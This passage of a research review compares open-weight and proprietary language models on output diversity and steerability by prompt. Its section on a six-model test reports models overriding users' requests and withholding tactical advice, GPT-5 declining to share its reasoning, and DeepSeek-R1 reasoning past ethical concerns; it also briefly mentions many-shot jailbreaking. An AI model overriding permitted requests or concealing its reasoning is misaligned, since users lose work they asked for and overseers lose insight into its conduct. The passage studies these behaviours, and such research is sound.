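Each model's average covers the other families' models of every age, so a low value means that the model is close to the whole collection, including the older models. The trend therefore doesn't show whether 2026 models are more similar to each other than 2024 models are.

### Could rising accuracy explain the trend?

Nearly all the prompts come from tests with right answers, such as school maths, trivia, reading comprehension and coding. As models improve, more of them will answer correctly, so their replies will become more alike even if their preferences and habits don't change.

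A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two older models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and otherwise pick a wrong option at random. They give the same answer 41% of the time. Two newer models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 81% of questions. A newer model and an older one agree on 55%, so the newer model is closer to the older models than they are to each other. This pattern would reduce the average distance on the map and look like convergence.

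Qiao and colleagues prove a theorem that gives this argument a more general form. For models $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{average difference} \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_A\varepsilon_A}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_B\varepsilon_B}{2}}$$

The difference is between the probabilities the two models give to possible responses, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). $\eta$ is the same measure applied to the two distributions that training pushes the models towards. $\varepsilon$ measures how far each model is from its target, and $\kappa$ limits how much more common any prompt can be in the test than in training.

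If $\kappa$ is 1 for both models, $\eta$ is 0.05 and each $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, the difference can be at most 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.45. If each $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.02, the limit drops to 0.25. On a maths problem, $\eta$ is probably small because every developer wants the same answer, so models have to become more alike as their errors shrink. For a metaphor about time, two well-trained models could have different targets, so smaller errors need not make them more alike. The researchers can't observe any of these quantities for real models, and they offer the theorem only as a possible explanation of the trend.

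The accuracy explanation could be tested on the map, though nobody has done so. The prompt bank doesn't include the correct answers, but the original benchmarks do, so a researcher could mark the replies and compare only the cases where both models were right. If newer models were still closer together in those cases, accuracy couldn't be the whole explanation. Cases where both models were wrong would also be useful, because a shared wrong answer is better evidence of a common habit than a shared right one.

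Open-ended requests offer a partial check, because they have no correct answer for models to converge on. Qiu and colleagues found a trend on such requests, but its direction depended on how they measured similarity, so it isn't solid evidence of convergence. Rising accuracy, together with the influence of GPT-2, remains a strong candidate for explaining much of the map's trend.

### Variety in factual claims

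Wright and colleagues measure how many different claims a single model makes about a topic, whereas the map measures how far apart models are. They calculated the effective number of claims for 27 systems on 155 topics, including the Berlin Wall, free speech and K-pop. Their measure is broader than within-model diversity in the strict sense, because the requests on each topic differed in wording.

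Twenty-four of the systems are open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. The three proprietary systems are GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, all from OpenAI. A difference between the groups could therefore be specific to OpenAI's models rather than common to proprietary models.

Claims became more varied from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3, which is open-weight, and GPT-5, which is proprietary, so the rise occurred in both kinds of model. Part of it could come from longer or more detailed answers, which have room for less obvious facts. Comparing samples at equal coverage corrects for incomplete sampling but not for differences in how much detail models give.

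Larger models made less varied claims. In a regression, the effective number of claims per topic was about 910 for medium-sized models, 219 higher for small models (up to 8 billion parameters), and 186 lower for large ones (at least 27 billion). This result is based on the open-weight models, since OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of its models.

Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also seem more diverse because they make more mistakes. The method counts false claims the same as true ones, so a model that invents a different date for the fall of the Berlin Wall each time would look more varied. The researchers acknowledge that diversity should be considered alongside factual accuracy. Mistakes are less likely to explain the rise in diversity over time, since newer models generally make fewer of them.

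Differences in model size can confound comparisons between open-weight and proprietary models. Larger open-weight models complied with fewer harmful instructions in the robot test and made less varied claims in the claim study. If the proprietary models in a comparison are mostly larger, they could look safer and less varied for that reason alone. But GPT-5 made the most varied claims of any model in that study, so size isn't the only factor.

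Every system's output was less varied than web search results. The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average effective number of 3,110, which is a lower bound, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5. Giving the models passages from search results raised their effective number by about 657 on average.

The search comparison sets one model against 40 web pages, which usually have many authors. This is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to read search results or consult one chatbot. But to find out whether language models as a group cover less ground than the web, researchers would have to combine the claims of several models.

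### How both trends can be true

The map suggests that models are growing more alike, and the claim study finds that each model's answers are growing more varied. Both can be true. Suppose that in 2023 one model always mentions two facts about the Berlin Wall and another always mentions two different ones. If both models mention all four equally often by 2025, each model's answers have become more varied and the two models have become more alike.

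| Year | Within each model | Between models | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

If two models each doubled their effective number but became identical, someone who uses one model would see more facts, but someone who consults both would gain nothing from the second. Wright and colleagues don't report how much the claims of different models overlap, so we don't know whether this has happened.

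The prompts also differ. A trivia question has one right answer, so better models converge on it. An essay about the Berlin Wall could include any of thousands of true statements, and a model that knows more can include more of them. Greater knowledge could therefore move the two measurements in opposite directions.

The results also depend on the measure. When Wright and colleagues calculated the embedding similarity of the same responses, the general rise in variety over three years disappeared, as did the effect of model size. Only Gemma 1 and GPT-5 stood out from a flat trend. Embeddings barely capture some differences in meaning, such as negation. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94.

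### Two pools of time metaphors

The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind incidentally produced a comparison of open-weight and newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the models' metaphors for time, and rivers made up 90.2% of those from the 43 original models, all open-weight, and 80.5% of those from the 15 newer ones. This difference does not establish that proprietary models are more original.

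Of the 15 newer models, the six from Anthropic are proprietary. The five from OpenAI and four from Google need checking, because both companies also release open-weight models. None of the 15 is among the 43 older models.

The two pools also received different prompts. The older models were asked for a metaphor "involving" time and the newer ones for a metaphor "about" time. A single word can change how often a model gives its most common answer, and nobody has run both wordings on the same models.

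Some newer models gave lists of metaphors, and only about 60% of those lists included a river, which also widens the gap. Leaving these lists out of the newer pool cuts the gap roughly in half, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because the older pool contains lists too.

One or two unusual models could also have produced the gap. Each newer model contributed 50 replies, and a difference of 9.7 percentage points in a pool of 750 is about 73 replies. Because the groups also differ in age, size and developer, the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of access. A useful repeat would give both groups the same wording, match their release dates, and report the river's share for each model.

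### Separating access from what comes with it

Access, developer, size, release date and post-training overlap in all these studies. The comparisons below differ in how many of them they hold constant.

| Comparison | Result | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary and open-weight models in the robot test | Median violations of 23.7% and 72.8% | Access, developer, size, date, post-training |
| Gemini and Gemma in the robot test | Mean violations of 28.0% and 64.4% | Access, size, date, post-training |
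| Small and large open-weight models in the claim study | About 1,130 and 724 effective claims | Size, some training |
| Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning | Bias scores of 18.59 and 1.38 | Post-training |
| General and medical versions of 14 models in the robot test | Mean violations 3.4 points lower in the medical versions | Further training on medical material |

Post-training is the only factor here with direct experimental support, which comes from comparisons that isolate it and hold access constant. Comparisons in which access varies also differ in several other ways. The evidence on size and date is weaker but fairly consistent, since both predicted violations among open-weight models when Nakao and Takemoto included them in the same regression.

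The developer probably matters too, given how strongly families cluster on the map, though "developer" mostly means its training data and post-training. The robot regression found almost no remaining difference between families after adjusting for size and date, but it covered only four families and could easily have missed a real difference. Proprietary models also disagree with one another when a request puts two values in conflict, so being proprietary doesn't make models behave alike.

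None of these studies isolates the effect of access. A cleaner test would run the same open-weight model on the researcher's own computer and through a commercial service, with the same visible settings. Any systematic difference would have to come from what the service adds, such as a hidden system prompt or a safety filter. Outsiders can't do this with a proprietary model because they can't run it on their own computers. They could include access in a regression alongside size, date and developer, but only if developers disclosed the sizes of their proprietary models.

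The gap in the robot test helps predict how models will behave, but it is poor evidence that open weights cause the difference. A hospital choosing from models like those 72 should expect more harmful compliance from a typical open-weight model than from a typical proprietary one. It should still test the particular model, because some open-weight models did far better than their group's median. The result gives no reason to think that keeping the weights private would have made any of those models safer on that test.

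Open weights may still increase variety by letting people make new versions. The 14 medical models in the robot test all started from open-weight models, and their makers' training had mixed effects. The UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than their general counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models had higher ones. This training left the original models unchanged but gave people 14 more to choose from. A study that includes such versions will probably find more variation among open-weight models than one that counts only the original releases.

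## Measuring how far instructions move a model

Most of the comparisons so far look at how models respond to a request as it stands. Steerability is how a model's behavior changes when someone adds an instruction. Researchers can measure it the same way on open-weight and proprietary models, because the test needs only prompts and replies. The main tests use different definitions of success.

### Movement from the unsteered state

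Miehling and colleagues score a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts on several traits and treat the joint distribution of those scores as the model's profile. They define steerability as how far an added instruction can move this profile from its unsteered state.

Their benchmark uses short first-person statements that express either end of a trait, such as agreeableness. To steer a model towards agreeableness, the researchers list one or more agreeable statements in the system prompt as principles to follow. They then show the model other statements about the same trait and ask whether it would say them. Half of these are agreeable and half disagreeable, so a tendency to answer yes doesn't raise a model's score.

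Let $p$ be the unsteered profile on one trait and $p_k^+$ the profile after $k$ agreeable statements. Let $\hat{p}^+$ and $\hat{p}^-$ be the profiles of a model that always gives the agreeable answer and one that never does. The index for upward steering is

$$\gamma_k^+=\frac{W(p,\hat{p}^+)-W(p_k^+,\hat{p}^+)}{W(\hat{p}^+,\hat{p}^-)}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The downward index has the same form, with $\hat{p}^-$ as the destination. If each profile were a single number between 0 and 1, a model that went from 0.8 to 0.9 after an agreeable statement would have an upward index of 0.1. If a disagreeable statement took it from 0.8 to 0.3, its downward index would be 0.5. A negative index would mean the model moved the wrong way.

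The study covered six open-weight models, two each from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. With a single steering statement, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.20 on personality traits when steered upward and 0.66 when steered downward, while IBM's Granite 7B averaged 0.07 and 0.19. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models tend to be easier to steer down than up. The paper prints the downward values with a minus sign, apparently to mark the direction.

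The starting point may explain much of this asymmetry. The index divides a model's movement by the whole range, not by the room it has left, so a model that starts at 0.8 can score at most 0.2 upward. Llama 3's two scores imply an average starting point between 0.66 and 0.80. If it started at 0.80, it used all of its upward room and 83% of its downward room. If it started at 0.66, it used 59% of its upward room and all of its downward room. The averages therefore can't show whether Llama 3 is harder to steer upward or had little room left to move.

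More advanced models generally moved further and levelled off after fewer statements, perhaps because they can infer a persona from one or two. Phi-3 medium sometimes moved less when given more statements. Miehling and colleagues suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, may also make some models resist this kind of steering.

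The benchmark measures less than the definition covers. Each statement is labelled for only one trait, so the researchers could track only one trait at a time. If a model steered towards agreeableness also became more politically liberal, the agreeableness index would not show it. Yes/no answers may also be a poor guide to ordinary replies, as Song and colleagues found with their personas. In one free-form check, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B whether it often started arguments. Unsteered, it replied that it was an AI assistant with no personal interactions. With one callous statement in the system prompt, it claimed to love stirring the pot.

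The baseline also matters when instructions become more exact. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested three small open-weight models with targets at three levels of detail. For example, the target could be to express autonomy, to express it through self-directed choice, or to include the term "self-authored". GPT-4.1 mini scored how well each reply expressed the target, from 0 to 4. On personality targets, a plain instruction raised Gemma 2 9B's average from 0.45 to 2.57 at the broadest level and from 0.05 to 2.87 at the most exact. Gemma's score rose more at the most exact level mainly because it almost never used the required terms unprompted.

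### Answering as a particular community

A target can also come from a group of people. For STEER-BENCH, Chen and colleagues chose 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities across 19 subject areas, such as parents and people who don't want children, or keto dieters and vegans. For each topic both communities discuss, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each side under neutral names. GPT-4o then wrote open questions with a typical answer from each community, and four-option multiple-choice questions. A model's score is the share of multiple-choice questions on which it picks the option GPT-4o assigned to the target community. The paper reports 5,552 of these questions, apparently counting each one once per community.

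Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with five kinds of prompt: the question alone, 12 sample answers on other topics, the community's name, 12 sample answers on the same topic, and same-topic answers plus the name. The best models reached about 65%.

Random guessing would score 25%, but a model that can't be steered could average up to 50% across two communities that answer a question differently, because always picking the same option can be right for one of them. GPT-4o was prompted to try to write such questions. A score of 65% may therefore be only about 15 points better than that of a model that can't be steered.

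Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. The table gives results for three models that Chen and colleagues steered both by prompting and by fine-tuning.

| Open-weight model | Sample answers in the prompt | Fine-tuning on sample answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.7% | 56.5% |

The gaps between models were sometimes much wider on individual subjects. On abortion, when given sample answers on the same topic, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 81.2% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28.1%, close to guessing. Nearly all models did well on diet and religion and worse on music and technology, perhaps because a community's taste in music is harder to infer than its position on eating meat.

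Ten of the 13 models are open-weight. The other three are Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini outscored several open-weight models that Chen and colleagues call larger, although Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published the sizes of these two models. GPT-4o mini may have had an advantage, because a closely related model wrote the questions and chose the correct answers. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, scored poorly with every prompt. Chen and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too little English text, but an error in reading its answers could also explain this.

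The best prompt differed between models. Both Claude models did best with only the community's name, which suggests that they had already learned much about its members' views. Mistral 7B depended much more on sample answers on the same topic. A benchmark with a single prompt format would therefore favour one kind of model over the other. The effect of adding the name to the sample answers is less clear, because the paper's appendix includes the name in the template for sample answers alone and omits it from the template for answers plus the name. Either the captions or the experimental conditions were swapped.

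The comparison between people and models doesn't show how people would have scored on the models' test. According to the abstract, human experts reached 81% accuracy, more than 15 points above some models. That number seems to be the Cohen's kappa of 0.815 between the combined answers of four annotators and those of GPT-4o, and kappa isn't an accuracy because it corrects for chance agreement. The annotators also chose between two options, while the models chose among four. The agreement does show that the labels are reasonable. If both options were equally common, a kappa of 0.815 would mean that people and GPT-4o agreed about 91% of the time.

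### Distance from a target and side effects

STEER-BENCH marks each answer right or wrong, so a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. Chang and colleagues instead ask models to rewrite texts to match a target, given as a vector of four numbers for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas calculate each attribute, and the researchers rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.

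Suppose a text has difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.5. The user wants difficulty to fall to 0.3 and formality to stay at 0.5, but the model returns a text with difficulty 0.4 and formality 0.7. It has made two thirds of the requested move, with a side effect of 0.2 on formality. The steering error is the distance between the output and the target:

$$\sqrt{(0.4-0.3)^2+(0.7-0.5)^2}=0.22$$

Miscalibration is the error in the requested direction divided by the size of the requested move. Orthogonality is the unrequested movement divided by the total movement:

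$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{0.1}{0.3}=0.33\qquad\text{orthogonality}=\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}}=0.71$$

If the original was a friendly leaflet, the new version is easier to read but noticeably stiffer. It would still score fairly well on a test of reading difficulty alone.

None of these numbers is enough alone. A model that returns the text unchanged has no side effects, so its orthogonality is zero even though it ignored the request. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 135 of 1,024 prompts in one of the paper's tests. Its miscalibration on those prompts is 1, which shows that it didn't make the requested change.

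In the main test, Chang and colleagues paired each of 64 texts with 32 targets. Every target changed three attributes, and the prompts described large changes with "much" and small ones with "slightly". The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality of 0.718 was the best among the Llama models and about the same as in the leaflet example. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455 but did little to reduce side effects. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families showed the same pattern.

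Rewording the prompt reduced miscalibration in Llama 3.1 8B, but side effects stayed severe with every wording the researchers tried. Miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added specific advice on how to change each attribute and dropped the usual request to leave everything else alone.

One reason is that the models tend to change some attributes together. When told to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also made it more formal. Its steering error was 0.404 for requests that moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 for requests that moved them in opposite directions, such as making a text harder to read but less formal.

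Some apparent side effects could come from the choice of formulas. The reading-difficulty score depends only on the length of words and sentences, so a rambling sentence full of slang can count as difficult. Chang and colleagues chose simple formulas because anyone can check them. That is a reasonable trade-off, but the results may not carry over to qualities such as tact.

This study also gives the most direct comparison between open-weight and proprietary models. GPT-4.1 had a median steering error of 0.429, apparently the best of any model on a single attempt, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.023 higher. When the researchers sampled four rewrites from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one closest to the target, its median error fell to 0.404. A few retries therefore made more difference than switching from a good open-weight model to the best proprietary one. However, retrying is practical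 only if the user can score each attempt, which is easy for reading difficulty and much harder for tone.

### What models do when they don't comply

In August 2026, Jalal-Kamali reported a test of six models that recorded whether they refused, argued or asked a question, which a low steerability score doesn't show. The test used 300 requests, each with and without a steering instruction, so every model served as its own baseline.

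The requests came in three groups of 100:

- In values-conflict requests, the instruction pushed for an unkind or unsuitable tone, as in the cheerful reply to a grieving friend.
- In reasoning-elicitation requests, the instruction asked the model to show its reasoning. One user wondered whether to call an ex, then asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.
- In reasoning-suppression requests, the instruction told the model to leave ethics out. One user had missed a deadline at work and wanted a strictly pragmatic plan for self-protection.

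All six models then judged every response without knowing which model had written it. Each judge chose one label from a fixed list, such as full compliance or refusal with an alternative. The final label was the most common choice among the five models that hadn't written the response. The study collected 4,080 responses and 24,480 judgments, including those for 40 extra requests used to validate the method.

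The models already differed before any steering. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied fully with all 100 values-conflict requests, while Claude Opus 4.7 complied fully with 35 and mostly asked clarifying questions about the rest. Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42, and none of the remaining models did so on more than five.

The next table shows some of the results for suppression and values conflict. "Overrode" means the model raised ethical concerns and withheld the tactical advice. "Objected" means it gave the advice but openly criticised the instruction.

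| Model | Access | Overrode, unsteered | Overrode, steered | Objected, steered | Offered an alternative in a values conflict, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 39 | 8 | 17 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 24 | 16 | 5 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 37 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Proprietary | 25 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 57 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
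| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 77 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only Opus and GPT-5 resisted the suppression instruction at meaningful rates. When they resisted, Opus usually objected but did the task, so users still got what they asked for, while GPT-5 usually withheld the advice.

Llama overrode the request more often than any other model when it had no instruction, but never did so when given one. From its unsteered behaviour alone, one might have expected it to be the hardest model to move. The size of its shift is uncertain because judges agreed poorly on how to label the unsteered responses (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34), though they agreed well on which steered responses resisted the instruction (0.90).

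When pressed to adopt an unsuitable tone, Opus and GPT-5 usually declined and offered a better version. Llama complied fully with 46 requests, complied with 30 more but added a disclaimer, and flatly refused 11. Llama was more steerable here, but most people would probably prefer Opus's alternative to a playful note about a death.

The models differed most on the elicitation requests. GPT-5 answered the question but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests, which no other model ever did. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to keep its reasoning private, in which case this is a narrow rule and not a general resistance to instructions. Every model, including GPT-5, fully adopted the requested style or format on at least 18 of 20 validation requests.

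The number of GPT-5 responses labelled as discussing values also fell, from 82 without the instruction to one with it. GPT-5 may have discussed values in more responses than these counts show, because each response could receive only one label. An answer that discussed honesty at length would count as withheld reasoning if it began by declining to share the steps.

The outputs also don't show everything that happens in a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model whose responses included its reasoning. On 83 of the 100 steered suppression requests, that reasoning mentioned the ethical concern and then set it aside because of the instruction, and it never objected. The same could be true of the other models that complied, but their reasoning wasn't available.

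### Labels taken from the models' own responses

Jalal-Kamali wrote the list of labels after reading all six models' responses to the first 20 requests in each group. The list could therefore include behaviours that nobody had predicted, such as GPT-5 withholding its reasoning. But that label describes what GPT-5 did, down to typical phrases, so GPT-5 was likely to receive it most. Also, a model that replaced its real reasoning with a tidy summary, without saying so, would count as having disclosed its reasoning.

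Jalal-Kamali checked for this by repeating the analysis on the 80 requests per group that were not used to write the labels. No rate changed by more than 4.2 percentage points. Opus and GPT-5 together resisted suppression in 33 of 160 responses, compared with 1 of 320 for the other four models.

The check shows that the results don't depend on the particular requests used to write the labels, but the same six models supplied the responses in both parts, so it can't show that the labels suit other models. A seventh model might respond in a way that fits none of the labels, and Jalal-Kamali accepts that future models will need an updated list.

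The judges also saw a note about what each request was meant to test. When they judged a sample of responses again, they reproduced 96.3% of the original labels with the note and 86.6% without it. The gap was largest for suppression, at 16.7 points. The note's effect is far too small to explain the difference between 99 and 0 on elicitation, but the difference between Opus objecting 17 times and GPT-5 objecting 5 times is less certain.

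Each model also gave only one response to each version of a request, so the test can't show whether a model would resist the same request every time.

### Open-weight against proprietary models

None of these tests shows that either group is easier to steer by prompt. The persona benchmark and the study by Xu and colleagues include no proprietary models. STEER-BENCH includes three, and the rewriting study includes six, all from OpenAI. None of the studies compares matched pairs of open-weight and proprietary models.

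The six-model test has four proprietary models and two open-weight ones, if DeepSeek-R1 counts as open-weight. The paper calls Llama "the open-weight model", but also says that only four of the six models withhold their weights. Both models that resisted suppression are proprietary, but two models picked at random from the six would both be proprietary 40% of the time. The other two proprietary models, Gemini and Qwen3.7-Max, complied almost as consistently as Llama and DeepSeek did.

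Age is another possible explanation, since Llama 3.3 came out in 2024 and Opus 4.7 in 2026. Llama's open weights allowed Jalal-Kamali to study its clarifying questions through its activations, but that is a different form of steering from a prompt instruction.

How far prompting moves a model probably depends more on its post-training than on whether its weights are open. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares three small open-weight models and reports that prompting moves the two with heavy post-training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, far more than Pythia-2.8B-SFT. The models differ in other ways too, but the paper also reports that after Pythia was fine-tuned on examples of steered text, prompting became the strongest of the steering methods tested on it. Pythia's weights were open before and after fine-tuning, so access can't explain the change.

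Larger models also seem easier to steer with instructions, at least within a family. They scored higher on the persona benchmark and STEER-BENCH, and came closer to the requested amount of change in the rewriting study. As in the earlier comparisons, an apparent effect of access could therefore be due to model size.

All of the tests also leave out many newer models, including the proprietary GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and their successors, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. As a result, none of them compares gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5 nano, the closest match in the earlier list of pairs. The rewriting test would be a good first test for that pair, because its formulas need no judge and its 2,048 prompts would be cheap to run on both models.

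## Testing whether varied models are easier to steer

It seems reasonable to expect a model that answers the same email in several different tones to adopt any of those tones on request. The steering tests above can't confirm this, because none of them relates how much steering changes a model's replies to how varied its repeated replies were beforehand. A few recent experiments change how varied a model's replies are, how it responds to instructions, or both.

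### Variety without control, and control without variety

Suppose an email assistant starts every reply with either a formal "Dear" or an informal "Hi". Model A writes formally half the time, whether or not the user asks for formal language. Its replies have an effective number of 2, the maximum for two options, but users can't steer it. Model B writes formally 5% of the time by default and 98% of the time when asked. Its default replies are less varied, with an effective number of only 1.22, but it is much easier to steer.

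Variety does help in one respect, because a model that already writes formally half the time needs a smaller change in odds to do so almost always. Model B's odds of writing formally are 1 to 19 without the instruction and 49 to 1 with it, so the instruction multiplies them by 931. A model that starts at 50% needs a factor of only 49 to reach the same 98%. If an instruction multiplied the odds by 49 in every model, a model that started at 5% would only reach 72%, and the varied model would be easier to steer. But the factor also differs between models (for model A it is 1), and it can't be estimated from unsteered replies, which only show where a model starts.

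Raising the temperature can increase variety while making a model harder to steer. If the choice between "Dear" and "Hi" determines the tone, doubling model B's temperature from 1 to 2 replaces its odds with their square roots. It then writes formally 19% of the time when not asked to and 88% of the time when asked.

| Model | Formal, unasked | Formal, asked | Effective number, unasked | Movement |
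|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 2 | 0 points |
| B | 5% | 98% | 1.22 | 93 points |
| B at double the temperature | 19% | 88% | 1.62 | 69 points |

Between-model diversity is no better as a sign of control. If model C always writes formally and model D never does, a law firm can choose C and a skateboard shop can choose D, but neither can change its model's tone. A business that writes to both judges and teenagers would have to run both models and decide which one should answer each email.

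### How post-training narrows a model

Researchers documented the loss of variety before testing how it affects steering. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that language models over-represent some groups' opinions. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes replies less diverse than training on example responses does. RLHF trains a model to write replies that get high scores from a second model, which has been trained to predict people's preferences. West and Potts found in 2025 that base models beat post-trained ones at randomness and creativity.

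Part of the explanation is mathematical. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the model that RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, $r$ is the reward for that response, and a larger $\beta$ lets training move the model further from its starting point. If informal emails earn 0.5 more reward than formal ones, training multiplies the odds of an informal email by $e^{0.5\beta}$. A model that started at 50% would write informally 73% of the time with $\beta=2$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta=10$. A slight preference among the people who rated the emails can therefore lead the model to write informally almost every time.

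*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the narrowing to those ratings. It argues that annotators systematically favour familiar text, so typical answers get higher rewards even when unusual ones are just as good.

The formula covers only a model's default behaviour. Training could make formal emails rare without changing the instruction's factor of 931, and users who ask for formal language would then hardly notice. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that post-training turns models into generic, accommodating assistants, and that they often keep behaving this way when a user asks for something else.

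### Base, instruction-tuned and spectrum-tuned versions

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether post-training makes models harder to steer as well as less varied. It defines in-context steerability as a model's ability to use new information in the prompt to override its existing expectations and match a new distribution of outputs. A model needs this ability to predict one person's tastes from a few of their past choices. It mostly doesn't need it to answer a maths question after seeing some solved examples, because the examples only draw out knowledge it already has.

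The researchers compared three versions each of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the developer's instruction-tuned version, and their own spectrum-tuned version. They made the last by training the base model further on task descriptions, each followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. These outputs could be one person's survey answers, a set of poems or draws from a random distribution. The training penalised errors only on the outputs, so the model had to spread probability across many possible outputs at first, then adjust as more examples appeared.

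The main measure is the loss on each new output $y_k$, given the description $z$ and the earlier examples:

$$\text{loss}=-\log p(y_k\mid z,y_0,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

The table shows results for a task that the spectrum-tuned models hadn't trained on, predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of their other answers. A model that gave the actual output a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

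| Model | Version | Loss | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 1.50 | 42.1% | 0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.10 | 40.4% | 0.223 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 1.36 | 42.6% | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 1.74 | 41.1% | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.35 | 40.6% | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 1.48 | 44.3% | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 1.57 | 41.6% | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 1.76 | 39.4% | 0.024 |
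| | Spectrum-tuned | 1.42 | 41.7% | 0.005 |

Instruction tuning nearly tripled Gemma's loss but lowered its accuracy by less than two points. A loss of 4.10 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.7% for the person's actual answer, compared with 22% for the base model. The loss rose so much because the tuned model was far too confident when its best guess was wrong. The loss therefore partly measures how narrow a model's predictions are. A model could shift its best guess correctly with every new example and still have a very high loss because it leaves so little probability for other answers.

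Accuracy is better evidence about steering, and instruction tuning does less damage to it. Across 76 comparisons on the full collection of tasks, tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35, made no significant difference in 33 and raised it in seven (these counts add up to 75, not 76). On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in only two of 24 comparisons. The tuned models can therefore still learn from examples in general, but are weaker specifically on tasks that require steering.

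Neither loss nor accuracy measures how far a model moves from its unsteered state, though. Both are averages over predictions the model makes after seeing at least one example, and Sorensen and colleagues don't subtract its score with no examples. A model that could already predict how most people answer the survey could score well without adjusting to any individual.

On the held-out multiple-choice tasks, spectrum tuning matched the base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, raised it in three and lowered it in two. The spectrum-tuned models had better calibration than both the base and instruction-tuned versions in nine of the 15. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models on all five tasks, but the instruction-tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base model on four of them. Whether post-training harms calibration therefore seems to depend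 on how the developer does it.

### Variety and steering in the same models

Sorensen and colleagues also measured variety directly. They wrote 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program could check, sampled 100 replies to each, and counted the distinct valid ones. With only a task description in the prompt, the base models averaged 5.8 distinct valid replies, the instruction-tuned models 11.7 and the spectrum-tuned models 36.7. With three examples added, the averages rose to 44.2, 20.7 and 49.2.

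Given only a description, the base models resembled model A. Their output was varied, but less than a fifth of it was valid, so the description gave users little control. The instruction-tuned models followed the description more than 70% of the time but kept giving the same few answers. With just three examples, the base models did much better than the instruction-tuned ones. Which version is easier to steer therefore depends on whether the user provides a description or examples, and this may be why *Steerable by Design* found that prompts shift heavily post-trained models further.

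Instruction tuning reduced both variety and steerability, and spectrum tuning preserved both, but a smaller comparison in the paper suggests that the two don't always change together. Sorensen and colleagues trained two more versions of each base model on equal amounts of data, one on part of the spectrum-tuning collection and the other on ordinary questions that test capability. Given only a description, the spectrum version produced 21.8 distinct valid replies and the capability version 12.7. Yet on the multiple-choice steering tasks, their losses were the same and their accuracies differed by about 1%. Some of the gap in valid replies could come from differences in validity rather than variety.

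These tests need open weights for three reasons. Calculating the loss requires the exact probability the model assigns to text that someone else wrote, which a service may not provide. The comparison also needs the base model, and Sorensen and colleagues note that companies often restrict access to the base versions of proprietary models. Finally, spectrum tuning starts from the base weights. Nobody outside the developers could run the same three-way comparison on Claude or Gemini.

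### Training a model towards one side

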